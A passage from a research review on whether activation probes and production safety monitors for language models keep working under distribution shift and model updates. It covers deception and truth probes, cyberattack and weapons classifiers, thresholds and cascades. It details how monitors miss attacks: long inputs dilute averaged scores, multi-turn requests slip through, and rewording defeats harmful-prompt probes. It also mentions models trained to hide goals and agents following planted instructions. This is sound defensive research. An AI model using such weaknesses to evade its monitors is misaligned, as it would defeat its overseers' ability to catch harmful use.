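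The gain of 0.108 is too optimistic as a forecast because they chose each winner by its score on the test data. Two checks suggest that some of the gain is real. When they chose a winner on half of a dataset, it came first on the other half 45% of the time, against 6% by chance. They also generated a dataset for each of 16 deception types, and the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 cases. But it ranked among the top three in only eight, so the name of a deception type is only a rough guide to which probe will detect it.

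Even the matched probes did far worse than probes trained on the same distribution as the test datasets. Those probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. As with Yoo and Skapars, a linear probe could read the information, but the probes trained on other data learned the wrong direction.

### Truth across topics

Deception is hard to label because it depends on what the model is trying to do, so factual statements give a simpler test. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) collected statements that are true or false by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the other four.

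The same probes failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with a user who claims expertise (AUROC about 0.55). AUROC was equally low on statements that followed an instruction to act as a dishonest person, but that result is harder to interpret because Ying and colleagues count a true statement there as the lie, since it defies the user's expectation. A probe that responded only to factual truth would therefore score near 0.

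A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues infer that the model has a general truth direction, which probes trained on narrow data miss. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found less evidence of a general direction. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer to a question is correct. With Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred between three collections of general-knowledge questions, but not to or from biology and mathematics. Accuracy still dropped a lot when they trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, and no weighted sum of the six tasks' directions matched a probe trained on the seventh.

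The two results are compatible. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every dataset they tested it on, whereas Azizian and colleagues left out the target task. When Azizian and colleagues included it, a joint probe performed nearly as well as the task-specific ones. So one direction can work across many domains seen in training and still fail on a new one. The labels also differ, since a model can answer wrongly without any internal sign that the answer is wrong.

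Both teams also compared the probes' directions. Azizian and colleagues found cosine similarities mostly below 0.5, and a correlation of 0.59 between similarity and transfer. Ying and colleagues got a much closer fit by weighting the comparison with the covariance Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Suppose two activations are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1. The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.28. Weighting by variance raises it to 0.97, because the directions differ only on the second activation, which varies much less than the first. The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variance in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary similarity.

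The 98% figure is less useful than it sounds, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe trained on the target dataset ranks the target data almost perfectly, so any probe with similar scores must also rank it well. Computing the figure also requires target labels to train the second probe. The result does show that probes with directions at nearly right angles can rank inputs almost identically. This weakens the geometric part of Azizian and colleagues' argument, but not the losses they measured.

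Some probes fail when the wording changes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with a classifier that uses only word sequences. The word classifier got every answer wrong when it was trained on statements that one thing is larger than another and tested on statements with "smaller". In the same test, the published probe for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was right 7% of the time, and the one for the 70-billion-parameter version 55%. Failure can also depend on which layer is probed. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on statements without negation were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 they almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC near 0. They handled both kinds of statement only in the middle layers.

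### Harmful prompts and their wording

Probes for harmful requests also rely on wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but missed most harmful prompts from new collections. With one training set, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 41.7% of the prompts in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and wrongly flagged 14.0% of a new set of harmless prompts. With another training set, a probe on the 70B version caught 0.4% and wrongly flagged 5.4%.

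These rates all depend on a fixed threshold, so they mix errors of scale with errors of ranking. The first probe still flagged harmful prompts three times as often as harmless ones, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the harmful prompts. The second probe flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones, which suggests a problem with the direction itself.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes respond to by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt with something innocent, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 79.4% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o then rephrased the innocent versions, the probe flagged only 4.0%. A classifier that used only short word sequences was nearly as accurate as the probes on familiar datasets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes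 respond to typical phrasing and trigger words.

The drop to 4.0% is weaker evidence than the 79.4% because these probes tend to label anything unfamiliar as harmless, including most harmful prompts from new collections. They might also label rephrased harmful prompts as harmless, and testing those prompts would show whether they do. The model itself, when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, answered correctly for at least 99.5% of both harmful and harmless prompts.

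Training on more varied data greatly improves how well probes rank positive examples above negative ones. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trains probes on 28 of 29 datasets and tests them on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. The best probe design had a mean AUROC of 0.918, against 0.998 in-distribution. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, all five designs failed almost completely on several datasets, with less than 3% of one dataset classified correctly. The paper attributes this to drift in the scale of the scores. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also reports that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't carry over to another. Its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

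Another remedy is to change the prompts while keeping the same training datasets. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction to each prompt, asking the model to begin its reply by classifying the input, and read the activations at the end of the instruction. They held out each of 13 datasets in turn. On Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign raised AUROC on the held-out datasets by an average of 3.8 points. Asking the model to choose between classes A and B, without explaining either, raised it by 3.6 points, while appending an unrelated fact about the ocean lowered it by 0.1. Asking for a decision seems to help more than naming the right concept. The gains were similar on Gemma and small on Qwen, where the probes already had little room to improve.

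### Training data that breaks the shortcut

A probe can use any feature that correlates with the label in its training data. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' test cases, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a question about a software fault. The standard probe flagged this answer as deceptive. The probe was trained on contrasting instructions, so it might have been detecting whether the answer suited the role.

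von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this possibility with 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. In the first test, true answers follow the ordinary assistant prompt and false ones follow the persona prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, both kinds of answer follow the persona prompt. A third test sets truth against obedience. The model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)", which is true but disobedient, and "[11]", which is false but obedient.

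These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| About 130,000 honest and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Plain and negated facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
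| Plain and negated facts, plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first row shows the type of probe that Natarajan and colleagues started from. Nearly all the earlier probes scored well below 0.5 in the last column, so they ranked obedient falsehoods as more truthful than disobedient truths. The largest training set produced one of the worst results there, so more data doesn't help if it all contains the same correlation.

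Von Klinski and colleagues built the probe in the last row to pass the third test. Its training set uses nearly the same facts as that of the probe above it, but adds examples in which the system prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer. These include both false answers that obey the prompt and true answers that disobey it, labelled by whether they are correct, so obedience doesn't predict the label. The probe's perfect score on the third test is therefore expected, but it also did best on the persona prompts, which weren't in its training data. It could still fail on a correlation that nobody has thought of. On the newer Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all the tests for known confounders but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

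*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studies probes used to detect whether a model treats a prompt as a test or as ordinary use. Standard probes classified more than 94% of ordinary-use prompts as tests when the prompts were formatted like a benchmark. Probes trained on pairs that separated format from context distinguished tests from ordinary use at every layer examined.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea on a larger scale, with 163,016 labelled conversations from 28 sources. Many of them start with an honest or dishonest answer, followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and an honest or dishonest reply. All four combinations occur, so an earlier lie doesn't reveal whether the last reply is one. Although the probed models wrote almost none of this text, probes trained on it transferred to the models' own writing.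 On politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.98 for all but the smallest of six models. On long transcripts of models working as agents, the probes kept improving as the training set grew from 3,000 conversations to about 153,000.

Probes can therefore work with text from other sources if that text is varied enough. The scoring method may also have helped. Hollinsworth and colleagues often add a closing question, score the conversation once with "Yes" as the model's answer and once with "No", and subtract one probe score from the other. This cancels whatever the rest of the conversation adds to both scores. It removes an offset specific to a single conversation, whereas re-estimating the means removes only an offset shared by a whole batch.

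Part of a probe's performance comes from the question the model is asked. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Their most flexible probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, while comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No", without a probe, reached 0.913.

### Frozen probes and the model's own confidence

Probes should be compared with such simple alternatives under shift too. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) made this comparison on a narrow task and found that frozen probes kept most of their advantage. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words, adds a stretch of random text, and asks which action belongs to one of the nouns. The pairs are new in every prompt, so the model can't rely on having memorized them. A probe reads the answer from the activations, and the detector compares it with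 the answer the model gives. The score is the probe's confidence if the two answers agree and minus that confidence if they disagree. For example, if the probe is 90% confident in one word and the model writes another, the score is −0.9, a strong sign of an error.

Ravulapalli and colleagues fitted the probes once for each of six models, then changed the words, the kind of distracting text or its amount. Averaged over the three changes, the probes' AUROC was 0.100 higher than that of the model's own confidence, measured by the gap between its two best answers. The probes had the higher AUROC for all six models under each change. The paper's figures for the same models without any shift average 0.120, so the shifts reduced the probes' advantage by about a sixth. With two changes at once, the average advantage was about 0.07, and it was negative for one model, OLMoE-1B-7B.

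This is good evidence that a frozen probe can survive a shift, but this shift is easier to survive because the task never changes and the probe detects something that the prompt states outright. Most of the benefit comes from comparing two answers, since across the larger set of 16 models the probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's. The reported 0.100 is a difference between two detectors, so it would stay the same if both got worse by the same amount. The paper also doesn't explain how a classifier fitted to one list of action words handles words from another.

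On ordinary questions, probes often detect wrong answers less well than the model's own confidence does, even without a shift. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 500 trivia questions, and confidence did better in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For the largest Pythia model, AUROC was 0.761 for confidence and 0.660 for the probe. Probes can, however, give a warning before the model has written anything. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports that probes for uncertainty did well in-distribution, but that out-of-distribution only one method, in one setting, beat a simple baseline that uses the probability of the answer.

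### Do sparse autoencoder features transfer better?

If a probe fails because it uses a mixture of useful and accidental features, separating the features first might help. A sparse autoencoder does this. It learns its features from a large general dataset without the probe's labels, so they can't reflect accidental patterns in a small training set.

The results so far are mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that ordinary logistic regression generalized better than probes on sparse autoencoder features across eight shifted datasets. Three of the datasets change the language of the text, three alter names or replace historical figures with cartoon characters, and two are harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logic. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), which tests whether a model's activations show that a question is answerable, found individual features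 that generalized well. The ordinary probe's accuracy on new datasets varied widely across ten random splits of the training data, so small differences in the data led the probe to learn quite different directions.

Using fixed features removes one source of error, but someone still has to choose among them, and a choice based on the training labels can favour a feature for typical phrasing as easily as one for deception. Yoo and Skapars' principal components were also a fixed list, and those that mattered most to the role-play probe transferred poorly. Descriptions of the components helped because they added a judgement about which contrasts should hold on other datasets. The same procedure would work with sparse autoencoder features, which researchers already label in words, but neither of the two autoencoder studies chose its features that way.

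## Monitors on production traffic

The probes in the previous section ran on text that researchers had collected and labelled, but a probe in production runs on whatever users send, from a one-line question to an entire codebase. Its operator has to choose a threshold before seeing most of those inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the monitors that Google runs on Gemini, its family of language models.

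### Data and thresholds for the Gemini probes

The probes read the activations of one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a user's prompt. The model computes those activations anyway, so running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model read the prompt. Cybersecurity is hard to monitor because a request to attack a system can look much like a request to defend one.

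Kramár and colleagues used 3,175 training prompts, nearly all of them short. They took ordinary user traffic for training from one Google product and for validation and testing from another. They chose thresholds on prompts unrelated to coding and tested them on coding prompts. The test data therefore differs from the data used to train the weights and from the data used to choose the threshold, as real traffic would.

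To make long inputs, the researchers surrounded short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers also built 2,147 long attack prompts but excluded 1,711 because the same requests appeared in the short training data. The miss rates for long inputs are therefore based on at most 436 prompts, and the researchers rather than users added the code around each request.

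The threshold minimizes a weighted average of the error rates eᵢ on the validation sets:

loss = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In their loss, Kramár and colleagues give a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about security 2. They chose these weights because they almost never want to flag ordinary users and because attacks are rare. Suppose one threshold flags 1% of ordinary prompts and misses 5% of attacks, while a higher one flags 0.3% and misses 10%. Counting only these two errors, the losses are (50 × 1% + 5 × 5%)/55 = 1.36% and (50 × 0.3% + 5 × 10%)/55 = 1.18%. The higher threshold has the lower loss, although it misses twice as many attacks. Kramár and colleagues set their own thresholds without any long prompts.

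### How averaging hides a short request

A probe scores every token, and the operator needs one score for the whole prompt. The simplest method is to average the token scores v₁, …, vₙ:

f = (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n

Suppose a monitor averages its token scores and flags any prompt whose average is above 0. If 20 tokens that indicate harm score 10 each and all others score −1, a 100-token prompt averages (200 − 80)/100 = 1.2 and is flagged. A 900,000-token prompt with the same 20 tokens averages −0.9998, while a harmless prompt averages −1. Lowering the threshold for long prompts would hardly help, because the average scores of harmless codebases are likely to differ by much more than 0.0002.

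An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight:

f = Σ exp(aⱼ)vⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ)

The probe computes aⱼ from the activations at token j. If a is 5 for the telling tokens and 0 for the rest, each telling token gets as much weight as 148 others. In the short prompt, the telling tokens get 97% of the weight, and the score is 9.7. In the long prompt, they get 0.3%, and the score is −0.96. To get half the weight in the long prompt, they would need an a of about 10.7, but training on short prompts does little to push a that high because 5 already gives them 97%.

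Taking a maximum avoids the dilution. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected computes an attention-weighted average within each window of 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. In the example, a window that contains only telling tokens scores 10 in both prompts, however much code surrounds it.

| How the token scores become one score | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
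|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest 10-token window (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest running average, linear probe | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Sum of 10 single-token maxima | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Sum of 20 single-token maxima | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
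| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The plain average looks usable on short prompts but misses almost every long attack. It rarely flags long prompts at all, so its low false alarm rate on them is not evidence that it works.

### Why some maxima raise false alarms

A maximum has the opposite weakness, because each extra token gives a harmless prompt another chance to produce a high score. If one harmless position in a million exceeds the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens sets off a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens does so 59% of the time. These figures assume that positions are independent, but neighbouring tokens resemble each other, so the real increase would be smaller.

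The design with 82.1% false alarms scores each token in 20 separately learned ways and adds up the highest score from each. All 20 maxima can rise with prompt length, and Kramár and colleagues set the threshold on short prompts, where the maxima are lower. The design also caught every long attack, so much of the problem may be that long prompts score higher overall, and a threshold that rises with length might help. Without an AUROC for the long prompts, it's unclear how well the design still ranks attacks above harmless prompts.

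Averaging over a window before taking the maximum suppresses isolated spikes. The running average in the table does this too, but only weakly. It updates at each token as

EMAⱼ = αvⱼ + (1 − α)EMAⱼ₋₁

with α = 0.5, so half of the score comes from the latest token alone. This probe also flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security that ran over several turns.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) smooth scores over more tokens when they train probes for Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. They average over 16 consecutive tokens in training, and in deployment they use a running average, which needs only one stored number. They also change the training loss, because each label describes a whole conversation while the probe has to judge it as it unfolds. If two conversations share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, an ordinary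 loss pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the opening. Their loss weights each position by exp(z), where z is the smoothed score, so a position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can then score the opening as harmless while adding almost nothing to the loss.

Kramár and colleagues also tried training on long prompts. The attention probe then missed only 1.3% of long attacks, with no change to how it combines tokens. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the training hardware, and the extra loading made training 22 times as expensive. This cost matters most to teams that train many probes, such as theirs, which used an automated search to try about 2,500 designs.

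Kramár and colleagues found that ordinary attention probes did slightly better than the window design on public datasets where training and test examples came from the same distribution. The window design also didn't handle every distribution shift well. It missed 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, compared with 13.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data included only 41 such conversations. Neither the probes nor the language-model classifiers solved the problem of people deliberately trying to evade a monitor.

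The 3.0% miss rate also depends on the weights in the loss. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after seeing how many attacks the probes missed. With a weight of 1, the selected design missed 10.0% of long attacks and 16.7% of short ones, and flagged 0.4% of long harmless prompts. Because attacks are rare, most alarms on long prompts would probably be false even at a false alarm rate of 1.2%.

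### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

An operator can reduce both kinds of error with a cascade, which sends doubtful cases to a slower but better classifier. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, raises an alarm for those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. To choose the thresholds, they start by sending every prompt to Flash, then gradually switch the lowest- and highest-scoring prompts to the probe alone, starting where this adds the least error per Flash call avoided.

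The best setting sent about 8% of cases to Flash according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. It had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, and one setting outperformed Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The advantage is uncertain because the error bars overlap and Kramár and colleagues chose the best setting using the test results.

Their overall comparison of the probe with Flash also depends on the weights. They report weighted test errors of 2.04% for Flash and 2.64% for the selected probe. Their separate error rates reproduce these averages only if a missed attack has weight 2, not the stated 5. A weight of 5 gives about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the probe, which is a wider gap.

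A cascade helps with distribution shift only if the shift makes the probe uncertain. The plain average gives a long attack nearly the same score as harmless code. If that score is below the lower threshold, the cascade never sends the prompt to Flash, so even a better second classifier couldn't correct the probe's mistake.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a similar cascade on real traffic. Their probe screens conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It passes suspicious ones to a language-model classifier, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Unlike in the Gemini cascade, the probe cannot raise an alarm by itself. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds about 1% to computation.

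The cascade ran in shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring live traffic without acting on the results. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the conversations it received. The probe raises too many false alarms to be used alone, but it is adequate as a filter.

The 0.05% is a flag rate that includes both correct and false alarms, so it sets an upper limit on how often harmless users would be refused. It doesn't measure how many harmful requests the system missed.

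The same paper gives a rare comparison of intended and actual refusal rates. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds for two earlier systems, which used language-model classifiers without a probe, to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%, both below the target but within a factor of three of it. An overall rate can still hide differences between groups of users. A probe with its threshold set to the same 0.1% on WildChat flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did.

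### When a score supports an alarm

An agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps, gives a monitor many chances to sound. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that operators should therefore count false alarms per task, because that is how people experience them. If each of n steps in a harmless task has a false alarm rate p, and the steps are independent, the rate for the task is

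1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step independently has a 5% chance of setting off the alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 40% over ten steps and 64% over twenty. If all the steps in a task always set off the alarm together, the chance stays at 5%, so the rate per step doesn't determine the rate per task. Even the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues report would grow to 4.9% over 100 independent requests.

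Gao also calculates how many harmless tasks are needed to set a threshold. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless tasks. The true false alarm rate is above 5% only if none of the m scores falls in the top 5% of the distribution, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. For that risk to be at most 5%, m must be at least 59. At the same risk, limiting the false alarm rate to 10% takes 29 tasks. By the same formula, limiting it to 0.05% takes 5,990. The tasks must be independent, so repeated attempts at one task don't count separately.

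Four benchmarks show what can go wrong at each stage. In one, a web agent's activations predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.874, but only 23 harmless tasks were available for setting the threshold. No threshold met the standard even for a 10% limit on false alarms, so Gao's procedure has a false alarm rate of zero only because it never raises an alarm.

In another test, the monitor had to recognise high-stakes inputs. It used both activations and text, and reached an AUROC of 0.957. The threshold had to keep the share of harmless inputs flagged within 5%, and with only 69 harmless examples, the highest score among them was the only threshold allowed. At that threshold, the monitor flagged 0.7% of harmless test inputs and caught 64.2% of high-stakes ones.

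The clearest failure of transfer came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools and some tool results contain planted instructions. The monitor predicted whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B would carry out those instructions. The test used different tasks from calibration but the same agent and monitor. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if any of the safe attempts set off the monitor. Thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate below 10% gave rates of 18.7% for activations alone and 20.0% for activations combined with text. Gao calculates that the activation monitor would have about a 0.2% chance of producing so many false alarms if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution.

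Another version of the activation monitor ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.922. But at the threshold for a 5% limit on false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instructions at least once. When the limit is low, the threshold depends almost entirely on the few highest-scoring harmless examples, which have little effect on AUROC. In an exploratory test on a benchmark for predicting refusals, Gao trained a monitor for low false alarm rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share of refusals caught at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms.

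These results come from benchmarks, so they don't establish how often monitors fail in production. The two agent tests used one layer of one small model, and the AgentDojo test had 38 cases, two fewer than Gao's planned minimum. More calibration data would not have prevented the failure on long Gemini prompts. Kramár and colleagues had 8,283 short harmless prompts for validation, which is easily enough by Gao's formula, but the formula's guarantee covers only inputs from the same distribution as the calibration data.

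### Developers' reports on probes in service

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes a deployed cybersecurity monitor with two stages. A probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic, and a language-model classifier judges what the probe flags. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agentic tasks, which reduces the mismatch that Kramár and colleagues found between short training prompts and long inputs.

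In one test, the system flagged 407 of 410 attempts by the model to exploit software flaws, after 27 turns on average. The attempts were far from independent, since they covered only 41 flaws, all in the same browser component. The test also could not measure false alarms, because every attempt was something the system should stop. Detection rates also depend on whether they count attempts or individual steps. As the 27-turn average shows, a monitor can catch nearly every attempt while letting many steps pass.

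Anthropic revised its classifiers several times in the following months. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026), the company says that a retrained cybersecurity classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A high false alarm rate in such a system may therefore be a choice rather than a result of distribution shift.

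The biology safeguards changed in the other direction. When Fable 5 launched, they blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote the rules for what counts as harmful, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, these diversions fell by about 85%. Rewriting the rules changes the correct labels, so it amounts to a concept shift even if users' questions stay the same.

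Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally responds to harmful requests, but gives no miss rate. Raising the threshold alone could cut diversions by 85%, so that figure isn't enough to tell how much better the classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It also says Anthropic kept a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the new model is more capable there. The right threshold therefore depends on the harm a missed request could do as well as on the distribution of scores.

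Such reports are good evidence that probes run in production and that developers revisit their error rates, but weaker evidence of how large those rates are. Google and Anthropic chose the tests themselves and haven't released the traffic behind them, so outsiders can't recompute the results or check which kinds of users get the false alarms. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the transparency and verifiability of that card with those of earlier cards and of OpenAI's and Google's cards, but it does not test the models.

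Developers can measure flag rates on live traffic much more easily than miss rates, because finding misses requires someone to label requests that the monitor let through. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor misses 10% of those, a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen requests to find one miss.

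## Monitors after the model itself is updated

A monitor can go out of date even if its users never change, because developers often compress or retrain the model it reads. The same prompt then produces different activations, while the probe's weights, scaling and threshold stay the same.

Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights to fewer bits. With 4 bits and a largest weight of 0.7, simple rounding puts the levels 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It keeps each weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction BA, so that the layer uses W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, B and A have 131,072 entries in total, while W has 16.8 million. QLoRA trains the same kind of correction on top of a quantized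 model.

### Which updates disturb a probe

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze them, and tested them after twelve kinds of update. The four monitors detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal data, and unsafe prompts among similar safe ones (the "refusal" monitor). Five updates were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA fine-tunes for general instructions, safety and privacy, and three more were the same fine-tunes with the LoRA updates merged into the model's weights. The last was a QLoRA fine-tune for safety.

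With six layers and five random subsets of the training data for each probe, the design has 2,880 cases. Three of the quantized versions weren't available for Gemma, which left 2,520. Duan counts a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and an AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all five forms | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
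| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The two LoRA rows agree because (W + BA)h = Wh + BAh, so merging changes only rounding errors. Some of the gap between LoRA and QLoRA may come from what the models learned, because the QLoRA row covers only safety training, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training.

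The number of cases also makes the percentages look more certain than they are, because each model had only four separately trained fine-tunes and probes from different subsets of the same data tend to fail together. However, when Duan repeated the safety fine-tune with three random seeds, the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024.

The monitors differed greatly in how well they held up:

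| Monitor | AUROC before update | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Large drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 7.9% |

The high-stakes monitor lost the most recall (the share of positive examples it catches) at a 1% false positive rate, although its AUROC barely changed. These recall figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples, and 1% of those is one or two prompts. The medians include the quantization cases, so the typical loss after fine-tuning was probably larger.

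Duan suggests that personal data is a narrow, surface-level property, which the model may represent in directions along which its activations vary little. Fine-tuning could easily displace such directions. The privacy fine-tunes also retrained the model on text containing personal data. But retraining a behaviour doesn't always disturb the monitor for it, since the refusal monitor held up well under safety training.

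### The signal moves but survives

A fall in AUROC could mean that the updated model no longer represents the property, or that it now does so in a different direction. To distinguish these, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. For example, if a frozen probe had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, a new one would reach about 0.898. The updated models still represented the property, but in a different direction from the one the old probes used.

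New probes need labels, but a repair called realignment doesn't. It runs a set of unlabelled prompts through both models and looks for a matrix A that satisfies

A z′(x) ≈ z(x)

where z(x) is the original model's activation for prompt x and z′(x) is the updated model's. The frozen probe then reads Az′ instead of z′. Duan tried this in 216 cases. In 105 of them the probe didn't need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111.

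"Repaired" means that the probe regained at least half its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.68 would pass at 0.71. On average, though, the monitors returned to about their original AUROC. The personal data monitor reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the monitor for harmful prompts reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951. When Duan matched each updated activation with the original activation of a different prompt, the probes got worse.

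The pairs can identify a rotation that means and covariances can miss. Suppose an update rotates all activations by 90 degrees, so that one prompt's activation moves from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and another's moves from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). If the activations are white, their mean and covariance stay the same, so re-estimating these statistics can't detect the change. Running the two prompts through both models shows the rotation, and A can reverse it. This is the rotation R that re-estimated whitening doesn't correct when the inputs shift.

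After a model update, the operator can choose prompts and run them through both versions, so the concept is equally common in both sets of activations. This requires the old model or its stored activations. When the inputs shift instead, the operator usually has two separate collections, which may contain the concept at different rates. For example, a photograph from a new camera has no counterpart from the old one unless someone photographs the same scene with both.

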